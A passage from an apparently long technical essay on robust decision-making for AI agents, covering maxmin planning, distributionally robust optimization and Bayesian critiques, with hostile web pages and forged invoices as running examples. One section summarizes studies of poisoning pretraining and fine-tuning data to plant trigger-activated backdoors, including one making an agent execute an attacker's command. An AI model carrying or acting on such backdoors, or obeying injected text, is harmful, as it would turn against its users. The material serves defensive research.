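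The agent can still plan backward if it adds the remaining budget $d$ to the state. Let $Q_t(s,a,d,p)$ be the expected value of taking action $a$ when the next state follows distribution $p$ and the adversary has $d$ deviations left afterward. With $p_0$ as the normal distribution and $d \geq 1$,

$$V_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{Q_t(s,a,d,p_0),\; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} Q_t(s,a,d-1,p)\Big\}.$$

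At each step, the adversary either saves its budget or spends one deviation. Suppose that ordinary pages in the browsing task carry no risk and hostile pages carry a risk of up to 2%. The value of completing all 20 steps then depends on the budget:

| Hostile steps allowed | Worst-case value of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.68 |
| 3 | −2.35 |
| 20 | −59.8 |

The agent accepts the task if at most two steps can be hostile. If at most one can be, it also stops isolating pages, because isolating all of them leaves it with only 2 points and isolating only some would let the attacker use one of the others.

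Mannor and colleagues justify a small budget by showing that many deviations are unlikely if steps deviate independently and rarely. If each of the 20 pages has a 1% chance of being hostile, for example, there is a 98% chance that no more than one is. But attackers can break the independence by linking a hostile page to others they control, and an agent that follows those links could visit a dozen hostile pages in a row. A budget of one is more plausible when the user has picked 20 unrelated sites than when each page leads the agent to the next.

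The backward calculation also assumes that the agent notices each deviation after it happens. An agent that misses hidden text on a web page does not know how much of the budget the attacker has left. Mannor and colleagues study a second version, in which the adversary fixes the hostile states in advance and the agent never observes them. They prove that this version is NP-hard in general but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. The table is the same for both versions because all 20 steps are alike.

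### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

A maxmin planner may drop its own plan after a coin flip, as in the leaked credential example, or after learning something new. Economists call a chooser dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan beforehand but prefers another afterward, whatever it learns. An expected utility maximizer that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule avoids this problem.

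Suppose the agent that pays supplier bills knows that exactly 1% of invoices with new bank details are forgeries. Some of the emails containing these invoices carry a security badge. The designer has no idea how badges relate to forgery, since forgers might add them to all of their emails or none, and so might genuine suppliers. Before the agent looks for a badge, its best plan is to verify every invoice by phone, which is worth 8 − 0.1 = 7.9 under every distribution in its uncertainty set.

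Suppose the agent then looks, sees a badge, and updates every distribution in the set on that fact. In some of the distributions nearly all emails with badges are forged, and in others nearly none are, so the chance of forgery can now be anything from 0% to 100%. With a range that wide, an agent following the maxmin rule declines the invoice. It would also decline if it saw no badge. Looking therefore turns a plan worth 7.9 into a refusal worth 0, and an agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 7.9 points to avoid looking.

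The example adapts one from *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014), in which an agent has to predict whether an event with a known probability of two thirds will happen. It plans to predict that the event will happen, but after seeing a signal of unknown relevance it tosses a coin instead. Statisticians use the term "dilation" for this widening of the range of probabilities. Dilation can reasonably describe what the agent knows about a particular case, but combined with the maxmin rule it makes free information harmful.

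### When the adversary moves

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In the first, an adversary chooses a distribution from the set before anyone sees the signal, while in the second it chooses afterward. In the first game, the original plan remains right after the agent sees the signal. In the second, the agent should expect from the start to act on the updated set. The second game can leave the agent worse off because the adversary also sees the signal and may make better use of it.

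A designer can therefore ask which game an attacker is playing. By the time the agent sees the badge, the invoice is already genuine or forged, and the attacker can't turn a genuine invoice into a forgery in response to the badge. If the 1% figure is reliable, the first game describes this case better and the agent should keep verifying. A hostile website is closer to the second game, because it can choose its response after seeing the agent's latest request.

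The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different solution in 2003, called recursive multiple priors. They require the uncertainty set to be rectangular, which in this setting means it contains every combination of a probability for the signal with probabilities for what follows each signal. Grünwald and Halpern confirm that updating on the signal is then always optimal by the standards of the original plan, so the planner can work backward without ever wanting to change course. Epstein and Schneider also proved a converse, that a rectangular set can represent any preferences that satisfy their axioms, including dynamic consistency. Iyengar took his rectangularity assumption from their work.

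But consistency has a drawback here too, because the agent must ignore the 1% figure to achieve it. The smallest rectangular set that contains the agent's beliefs about badges is the set of all distributions, including those in which every invoice is forged, so the agent declines from the start. Recursive priors suit an agent that faces a new and unrelated source of ambiguity at each step, but are a poor choice when it has solid knowledge about the task as a whole, such as the overall rate of forgery.

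Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probabilities that they set out in a series of posts from 2020, keeps the original set and changes the update. After an observation, the agent still keeps track of how likely each distribution made that observation, and of what its plan would have earned if it had observed something else. If $B$ is the event of seeing a badge and the plan is to verify when there is none, the agent in effect chooses

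$$\max_a \min_{p\in C}\big[\,p(B)\,E_p(u(a)\mid B) + p(\text{not } B)\,E_p(u(\text{verify})\mid \text{not } B)\,\big].$$

The difference shows up in the scores once the agent has seen a badge:

| Action after seeing a badge | Worst case, ordinary update | Worst case, infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −990 | −1.98 |
| Verify | −2 | 7.9 |
| Decline | 0 | −0.02 |

With the ordinary update, the adversary can assume that every email with a badge is forged. With the infra-Bayesian update, it has to respect the overall figure of 1%, so it can't make verification look bad. The agent therefore keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid looking at the badge. But its choice after an observation now depends on what it would have done after other observations. Some people find that odd, since those cases can no longer occur. In a long task, the agent would also have to track a great many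 of them.

### From small models to language-model agents

The methods in this section work best when the designer can list the states and search each uncertainty set efficiently. The designer of a language-model agent has no such list, because the agent's state is everything in its context and its next state may depend on any text an attacker could write. Finding the worst distribution would mean finding the most damaging web page for that context, which is what attackers try to do. Iyengar limited his method to problems small enough to solve exactly when the probabilities are known, and left a robust version of approximate planning for later work. Robust reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy that should still perform well when conditions change after training, uses the same framework. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models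 the change as an adversary's choice, and distinguishes cases by what the adversary and the decision maker each know.

A designer could instead plan over a few broad states, distinguished, for example, by whether the agent has read any untrusted text, whether it holds a password, and how much of the task remains. Robust value iteration on such a model takes almost no computing time and can indicate when the agent should isolate a page, ask its user or stop. The results depend on the limit the designer sets for each step. In the browsing task, lowering that limit from 2% to 0.2% raises the value of all 20 steps from −59.8 to about 1.8, so the agent accepts the task even if every page is hostile.

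## Worst-case optimization over data

The uncertainty sets so far have come from a designer's judgment, as with the 2% limit on the risk of each web page. Many designers also have records, such as every invoice a company received last year. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from those records and guards against every distribution within a stated distance of them.

### Distributions near the data

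Let $\hat P$ be the distribution in the records, $D$ a measure of the distance between distributions, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the input is $z$. A loss is one of the earlier scores with its sign reversed. DRO chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest:

$$\min_a \; \max_{P:\, D(P,\hat P)\le r} \; E_P[\ell(a,Z)].$$

This is the maxmin rule again, and the radius $r$ sets the size of the uncertainty set. When $r = 0$, the agent minimizes its average loss over the records.

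*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, gives a reason to use DRO even without attackers. DRO is a compromise between trusting an estimated distribution and guarding against every possible input. A planner who trusts the estimate tends to pick options that look good partly because the estimate is wrong, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Guarding against every possible input avoids this, but it gives remote possibilities the same weight as likely ones.

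The compromise depends on how the designer measures distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of each outcome:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{\hat p(z)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $\hat P$ is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that $\hat P$ rules out. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, a KL ball therefore excludes every such $P$, however large its radius. If the records contain no forged invoices, the agent will not guard against forgery.

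The Wasserstein distance between two distributions takes account of how similar their outcomes are. If the distributions are piles of sand, it is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both the amount of sand and how far it moves. A Wasserstein ball can include new inputs if they are close enough to recorded ones.

### How the KL adversary reweights cases

The worst case in a KL ball looks hard to find because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. But duality, a technique that replaces one optimization problem with another that has the same answer, reduces the task to a search over a single positive number $\lambda$:

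$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)\le r} E_P[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

At the best $\lambda$, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each recorded case by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Cases with large losses gain weight, and a larger radius lowers $\lambda$, which shifts more weight to these cases.

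In the invoice example, suppose 0.1% of recorded invoices were forgeries and paying a forged invoice scores 1,000 points less than paying a genuine one. With a radius of 0.001, the best $\lambda$ for evaluating payment is about 1,000, so a forgery's weight relative to a genuine invoice grows by a factor of $e$, or 2.72. The chance of forgery rises to 0.27%, which is enough to change the decision.

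| KL radius | Highest chance of forgery | Pay | Verify | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9 | 7.99 | 0 | Pay |
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 8.52 | 7.99 | 0 | Pay |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 7.28 | 7.97 | 0 | Verify |
| 1 | 22% | −211 | 5.79 | 0 | Verify |
| 6 | 91% | −902 | −1.12 | 0 | Decline |

The agent pays if the radius is below about 0.0004, verifies if it is between about 0.0004 and 5, and declines if it is larger. Most designers would have no intuition about either threshold.

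### Multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version without a fixed radius. The adversary may choose any distribution, but the agent discounts implausible ones by adding a penalty proportional to their KL divergence from the reference distribution $\hat p$. The value of an action is then

$$\min_p\big\{EU_p(a)+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\hat p)\big\} \;=\; -\theta\log\sum_s \hat p(s)\,e^{-u(a,s)/\theta}.$$

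Economists call these multiplier preferences. As $\theta$ grows, they approach expected utility. In the invoice example, the agent pays if $\theta$ is above about 790, declines if it is below about 0.3, and verifies in between.

*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that $\theta$ can also serve as the Lagrange multiplier for a fixed radius, which is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. The two versions can produce the same observed behavior but rank some plans differently. For example, an agent with $\theta$ = 1,000 values paying at 8.28 and pays, whereas an agent with a radius of 0.001 values it at 7.28 and verifies, even though its multiplier $\lambda$ is also about 1,000. The values differ because the first agent's includes the penalty, which is about 1 point here.

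*Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes* (Aygün, Laeven and Stadje, 2025) defines ambiguity aversion in terms of a preference for moving utility from better states to worse ones, and shows that multiplier preferences are always ambiguity-averse in this sense. But *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that the KL divergence penalty in these preferences gives the same values as risk-sensitive preferences, under which the chooser trusts the reference distribution but dislikes large losses more than their average would justify. In the invoice example, nobody could tell from the agent's choices whether it distrusted the 0.1% figure or disliked risk.

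An agent may doubt each of its competing models and also the weights it assigns to them. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) shows that a single KL penalty can represent both kinds of doubt if and only if they share the same parameter. A designer who trusts the forgery rate within each group of suppliers, but not the mix of groups, needs two parameters.

### Wasserstein robustness and sensitivity to inputs

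A Wasserstein adversary gains most where a small change to an input causes a large loss. Let $L$ be the largest change in an action's loss per unit of distance between inputs. Moving the data by an average distance of at most $r$ can then add at most $rL$ to the expected loss:

$$\max_{P:\,W_1(P,\hat P)\le r} E_P[\ell]\;\le\;E_{\hat P}[\ell]+rL.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on sensitivity. Suppose one invoice filter has an average loss of 1 and a sensitivity of 5, while another has an average loss of 2 and a sensitivity of 1. With a radius of 0.1, the bounds are 1.5 and 2.1, which favors the first filter. Increasing the radius to 0.5 raises them to 3.5 and 2.5, which favors the second.

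A very large radius makes the records irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result about investors who guard against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around past returns. As the radius grows without limit, the best plan is to split the money equally among all available assets.

Machine learning researchers used similar ideas to defend image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. In adversarial training, the developer alters each training example to increase the model's loss and then trains the model on the altered version. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived a form of this procedure from DRO. They replaced the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$ on the cost $c(z,z_0)$ of changing an example $z_0$ into $z$, and showed that

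$$\max_P\big\{E_P[\ell]-\gamma W_c(P,\hat P)\big\}=E_{\hat P}\Big[\max_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\}\Big].$$

The developer can search for the worst change to one example at a time, rather than searching over every distribution an adversary could choose. If the loss varies smoothly with the input and the penalty for changing an example is large enough, this search is easy, and the method guarantees a bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues limited their guarantees to small and moderate changes. They also proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose response has a sharp corner. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, and adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

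### Choosing the size of the set

A designer can base the radius on statistical confidence. If the designer reverses the two distributions in the KL divergence, the ball contains every distribution that passes a standard test of fit to the records. If a company finds one forgery among 1,000 invoices, the test at the usual 5% significance level allows a forgery rate of up to about 0.44%, so the agent verifies. With ten forgeries among 10,000 invoices, the observed rate is still 0.1%, but the limit falls to about 0.18% and the agent pays. The reversed ball can also include outcomes missing from the records, so after 1,000 invoices without a forgery, it allows a forgery rate of up to about 0.2%.

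Hansen and Sargent suggested asking how easily a statistician could tell the reference distribution from the adversary's worst one. Suppose the statistician initially considers both equally likely, then picks the one that better fits the records. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. A designer might guard only against distributions for which this chance is at least 10%, because a statistician would probably have detected the others from the records. With 100 invoices, the statistician would confuse forgery rates of 0.1% and 1% about 23% of the time, so the agent should allow for a 1% rate. With 500 invoices, the chance of error falls to about 6%, so the designer could exclude the 1% rate.

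Both methods assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the records. This is often reasonable for a supplier's spelling mistakes, but not for an attacker who is waiting to attack. Each harmless version of postmark-mcp would have made a harmful one look less likely under either method.

Designers can instead ask how much performance they lose by adding a given level of protection when the original estimates are right. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called this loss the price of robustness in a 2004 paper of that name. Their method protects a plan against any $\Gamma$ of its $n$ uncertain quantities taking their worst values at once. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that the plan violates a given requirement is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$. With 100 uncertain quantities, protecting against any 31 taking their worst values keeps that chance below 1%,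 so the planner doesn't need to protect against all 100 doing so. An attacker who controls many of the quantities breaks this independence, as linked hostile pages did in the browsing task.

In the invoice example, a radius of 0.001 reduces the agent's average payoff by 1.01 points per invoice, because the agent verifies when paying would have been better on average. The loss stays the same up to a radius of about 5, then jumps to 9 points when the agent starts declining. If the agent couldn't verify by phone, it would switch from paying to declining at a radius of about 0.014.

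### Injected instructions and distance from past data

DRO works well for gradual changes, such as a new mix of suppliers or a different invoice layout. Prompt injection is harder to describe as a distance from past data. If no recorded email contained an injected instruction, a KL ball of any radius excludes such emails. A Wasserstein ball can include them, but someone has to decide how far an injected email is from an ordinary one.

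Suppose the designer measures distance in changed characters, and turning a genuine invoice into a forgery means changing 10 characters of the bank account number. If the radius allows an average change of 0.1 characters per invoice, the adversary can forge another 1% of them, so the agent verifies. If it allows an average of 8, the adversary can forge 80%, and the agent declines every invoice with new bank details. A designer thinking about ordinary variation could easily consider a radius of 8 very small, because genuine invoices may differ from one another by hundreds of characters.

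Adversarial training often limits how much each input can change, rather than the average change across inputs. A limit of 5 characters would exclude both this forgery and a hidden sentence of 200 characters. A limit of 200 would include the hidden sentence but would also let the adversary rewrite the account number, the amount and the supplier's name on every invoice. An agent that guarded against all of those changes could not act on anything the invoice contained.

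Measuring distance by meaning would avoid some of these problems, since a changed account number would no longer count as a minor edit. But the designer would need a measure that an attacker couldn't fool. The designer could instead base the distance on who can change each part of the input. Sinha and colleagues note that a designer can assign an infinite distance to changes in some parts of an input, so that the adversary doesn't change them. For an agent, those parts might include the user's request and the supplier's phone number on file.

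A stranger's email needs the opposite treatment, because its author can write anything with no extra effort. The distance then puts no limit on the untrusted text, and the worst case is the most damaging email anyone could write. A contamination model suits such email better because it limits only the share of hostile messages, but past data may be a poor guide to that share.

### Poisoned data and guarantees based on shares

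Attackers can also corrupt the records themselves. The statistician Peter Huber introduced the contamination model in 1964 to study such problems, and many guarantees in robust statistics still depend on the share of corrupted data. For example, if 1% of the invoices in a company's records are fakes with arbitrary amounts, the median amount must still lie between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of the genuine invoices. One enormous fake, however, can move the average by any amount.

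More training data might seem to strengthen a guarantee of this kind for a language model, because an attacker would have to write more text to corrupt the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

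The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The intended behavior here was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Corrupting 0.1% of that data, a share used in earlier research, would have required about 600 times as much text.

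Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack.

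The study's 250 documents made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and the pretraining experiments stopped before the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The study therefore did not establish that 250 documents could make a deployed agent steal money. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. It also argued that attackers had more trouble getting their documents into a training set than writing enough of them.

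In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

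| Model size | Trigger in the user's own request | Trigger in injected text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The first kind of trigger was a type of file path that could appear in ordinary requests, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. Clean training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. But the attack used far more text than the 2025 attack. In a single training run of the largest model, Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and an injected trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. All three model sizes had the same amount of training data, so the experiment could not show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still be enough with more data. The models were small by current standards, and the backdoor produced one fixed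 type of command.

These results are consistent with mathematical guarantees based on the share of data that is poisoned. Such guarantees usually concern average performance, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged because its triggers are rare. Before the later training stages, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became, on average, at predicting clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ grew. The damage was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ varied with model size and training time. They also proved that $a$ is generally 2 when the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. This is reassuring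 about a model's general quality, but it does not limit what the model does when its input contains a trigger.

A designer who worries about backdoors may therefore want a guarantee that holds against a given number of poisoned documents. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one for classifiers in 2020. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned document can affect only one model, so 250 documents can change at most 250 votes. Even if all the models would otherwise agree, the developer needs more than 500 models to guarantee the result, which is impractical for large language models.

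An agent that searches for documents while it works faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. Ten poisoned pages are a negligible share of a million-page collection, but they could be all ten results for the query an attacker targeted. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions before it takes them more practical than relying on clean data, because the attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's command.

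## The case for expected utility with a model of the attacker

The uncertainty sets in the previous sections limit how much harm an attacker could do, but they don't describe what attackers want or how they respond to a defense. Supporters of expected utility think an agent should use information about both. They agree that an agent should be suspicious of email from strangers, but in their view this suspicion is a belief about other people and belongs in the agent's probabilities, so the agent can go on maximizing expected utility. This position is Bayesian, meaning that the agent has a single probability distribution and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

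### Suspicion as a probability

Ellsberg's urns look like a counterexample, because no single probability of red explains why people prefer the known urn for both colors. Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, replies that people may suspect whoever is offering the bet. Suppose you think there is a chance $s$ that this person will make sure the unknown urn contains none of the color you pick, and that otherwise you would win half the time. Your chance of winning is then

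$$(1-s)\cdot\tfrac12 + s\cdot 0 = \tfrac12(1-s).$$

If $s$ is 10%, you have a 45% chance of winning with either color from the unknown urn, so you should prefer the known urn both times. The contradiction depended on the unknown urn having the same contents whichever color you bet on, and you no longer believe it does.

The same approach works for invoices, where 1% contamination gave the same scores as raising the probability of forgery from 0.1% to 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% = 1.099%. Contamination puts its extra 1% on whichever state is worst for each action. Forgery is the worst state for both paying and verifying, and declining scores 0 in either state, so a single higher probability of forgery reproduces all three scores. In the leaked credential example, revoking and ignoring have opposite worst states, so no single probability fits. A Bayesian would conclude that the designer's 1% was in effect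 a forecast that forgery is about eleven times as likely, which the designer should be able to defend with evidence about forgers.

### Gambling on known odds

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that the maxmin rule does not provide the caution that makes it attractive. A chooser who follows the rule guards against unfavorable probabilities by assuming the worst ones, but then gambles on those as freely as an expected utility maximizer would. In his example, the Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and have to open drawer A or drawer B.

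| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average +$3) | +$2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average +$5) | +$10 |

Suppose you know the odds inside the drawers but have no idea which box you face. Box 1 is the worst case for both drawers. Drawer A is worth $3 there and drawer B only $2, so someone following the maxmin rule picks drawer A and loses $1,000 99% of the time. Soares expects most people to pick drawer B. An expected utility maximizer who thought the boxes equally likely would too, since drawer B is then worth $6 and drawer A $4.

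The example is less damaging to maxmin than it looks. If $p$ is the probability of Box 1, drawer A is worth $5-2p$ and drawer B is worth $10-8p$, so drawer A is better only when $p$ is above 5/6. A maxmin planner who could rule out values that high would pick drawer B. The example also treats dollars as utility. Anyone who cared more about losing $1,000 than about the occasional large win would reject drawer A under either rule.

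Soares draws the same lesson about utility. He considers a choice between a sure $100 and a bet that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die shows a 1, in which case he owes $898. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the sure $100 because the loss would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the amounts were units of utility, he would take the bet, because they would already account for that difference. In the invoice example, if a stolen payment could bankrupt the company, the company might score that outcome at −9,990 instead of −990. Its agent would then verify whenever the probability of forgery exceeded about 0.02%, without needing a worst-case rule.

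Soares also objects that a maxmin planner stays defensive even when its environment turns out to be harmless. He says a Bayesian defends just as carefully and does just as well in games against a real adversary, and earns more in all other games. He would therefore ask the maxmin planner, "Why ain't you rich?" That question is fair to a planner whose set contains every probability from 0% to 100% and never shrinks, but less fair to one that rules out probabilities as records accumulate, like the company that narrowed its range after 10,000 invoices.

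Soares allows that maxmin may be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. A designer who suspects that an agent's probability estimates are too low could accept maxmin for the same reason.

### Sunk costs and misplaced habits

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) dispute that the common answers to Ellsberg's problems are rational. They argue that anyone who defends those answers must also accept behavior that most economists would consider absurd, such as paying to avoid free information, as in the security badge example. They accept that people may sensibly restrict their own future choices to guard against an opponent or an addiction. But ambiguity is part of the chooser's own model of the world, which the chooser can change if it causes problems.

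The paper's 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives another example, about sunk costs. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Before a ball is drawn, you can buy a ticket that pays 10 if it is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow, and if not, you bet on black or red to win another 10. Without the ticket, the plan with the best worst case is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33. With the ticket, it is to bet on red, because you then win on all 80 red and yellow balls, which is worth 6.67 minus the price. A maxmin planner therefore buys the ticket at a price of 3 and bets on red, but refuses it at a price of 4 and bets on black. The price determines which color the planner bets on, even though by then it knows the ball is not yellow and the ticket decision is in the past.

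A defender can reply that the red bet was half of a hedge and that a good planner completes the hedge. An agent with the infra-Bayesian update would do so. A planner that updates in the ordinary way instead buys the ticket, switches to black and ends up with a plan worth only 0.33 in the worst case. A maxmin designer has to choose between these two behaviors, and completing the hedge seems much easier to accept.

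Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's answers as a sensible habit misapplied. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know something the bettor doesn't or can change the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. Participants then do the same in experiments where nobody can rig the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that also included compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. Of the participants who could combine the probabilities correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This suggests that much ambiguity aversion comes from confusion, but it fits poorly with the video experiment by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, in which the two explanations together made people without a reliable coin more cautious.

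An agent should ask whether the other side knows more than it does. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who suggested that investors are too cautious when both sides of a deal are equally ignorant, and not cautious enough when the other side is better informed. The sender of an invoice knows whether it is genuine, so an agent should be wary of the invoice. It has no such reason to be wary of unfamiliar but harmless uncertainty, such as how long a new supplier will take to deliver.

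### Robustness without ambiguity aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the usual models fail to show why ambiguity aversion is rational. But he thinks ambiguity is real and that the rational response is to seek robustness rather than avoid ambiguous options. In his account, a chooser has a set of reasonable probabilities and considers one action better than another only if it is better under all of them. Otherwise, the chooser should suspend judgment and look for a choice that is not arbitrary.

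He illustrates this with Pascal's wager, the argument for leading a religious life because the possible reward is so large. In his version, a religious life scores 9 if God exists and −1 otherwise, while a secular life scores −10 and 0. The religious life is better if the chance that God exists is above 5%. Now suppose there are $m$ rival gods, the evidence for each is equally weak, and following the wrong one scores −11. If one of them exists, someone who picks a faith at random scores $-11 + 20/m$ on average. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so the secular life is better whether or not any god exists. Choosing one particular faith would mean treating its god as more likely than the others for no reason. An agent with 25 contradictory emails, each presented as the only genuine warning, would be in a similar position.

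Nehring also proposed a specific rule, which he expects to prove too simple. The rule scores each action, at each extreme probability in the set, by where it falls between the worst and best reasonable options, and the agent takes the action with the highest minimum score. If the chance of a forged invoice is between 0.1% and 2%, paying is best at 0.1% and verifying is best at 2%, so the agent flips a fair coin between them. That seems wrong, because paying by mistake loses up to 17.8 points and verifying by mistake loses at most 1.01. Nehring answers that a chooser who finds the difference in stakes decisive should express this in its beliefs. Here the agent would have to rule out probabilities below about 0.2%, which is the kind of commitment a Bayesian would ask of it anyway.

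He also objects to Bayesians that a single probability cannot represent real ignorance, because it depends on how the chooser happens to list the possibilities. Suppose an agent has no evidence and gives each listed possibility an equal chance. If the list is "genuine" and "forged", it puts forgery at 50% and verifies. If its designer lists five kinds of forger separately, it puts forgery at 83% and declines.

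### When cautious choices look Bayesian

The disagreement matters less if both sides would choose the same actions. Kuzmics showed that users of Wald's approach always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, and *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) uses a 1984 lemma by the economist David Pearce to explain why. When there are finitely many actions and states, an action that is not best under any probability distribution does worse, in every state, than some random mixture of the available actions. Limiting the leaked credential is an example, since the coin flip beat it in both states.

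Sometimes the chooser does not need a coin, because an unpredictable price can serve the same purpose. Suppose an asset will be worth 1 or −1, and a maxmin trader puts the chance of 1 between 25% and 75%. At any known price between −0.5 and 0.5, this trader neither buys nor sells. But traders can also place limit orders, which specify in advance what to do at each price. If prices are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and carry no information about the asset's value, an order to buy below 0 and sell above 0 earns 0.125 more on average than one that makes no trade between −0.5 and 0.5, whether the asset is worth 1 or −1. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that with such orders, any choice an ambiguity-averse trader makes could also be made by an expected utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk.

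An agent could try something similar by revoking credentials when a warning arrives in an even-numbered second and ignoring other warnings. But unlike a trader facing a market price, the agent may face an attacker who learns the rule and chooses when to send. The results also don't cover agents that can neither randomize nor commit in advance, and such an agent may limit the credential even though no Bayesian would. Where the results apply, they guarantee only that some belief would justify the agent's choice, and that belief could be a poor forecast of what attackers do.

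### Modeling the attacker

Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that ambiguity models treat the degree of caution as a matter of taste, when it should follow from the opponent's incentives. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for working this out. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, offer it as an alternative to standard game theory, which they criticize for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and options. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, describe it, the analyst needs only beliefs about these things. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, brought the method to computer security. For an AI agent, a designer could apply it as follows:

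1. List the policies the agent could adopt and the payoffs that would follow from an attack or from no attack.
2. Look at the decision from the attacker's side: what success is worth to him, what an attempt costs, what he is able to do and what he believes about the agent.
3. Give each of these unknowns a probability distribution.
4. Draw many possible attackers from these distributions and find the best action for each. The share who attack is the forecast.
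5. Repeat this for every policy, since attackers may respond differently to each, and adopt the policy with the highest expected utility.

In the invoice example, let $G$ be what the forger gains if the agent pays, $c$ the cost of an attempt, and $\hat v$ the share of invoices he expects the agent to verify. A phone call always exposes him, so he makes an attempt only if his expected gain exceeds his cost. If the agent in fact verifies a share $v$, the forecast is

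$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid v) = \Pr\big[\,G(1-\hat v) > c\,\big],$$

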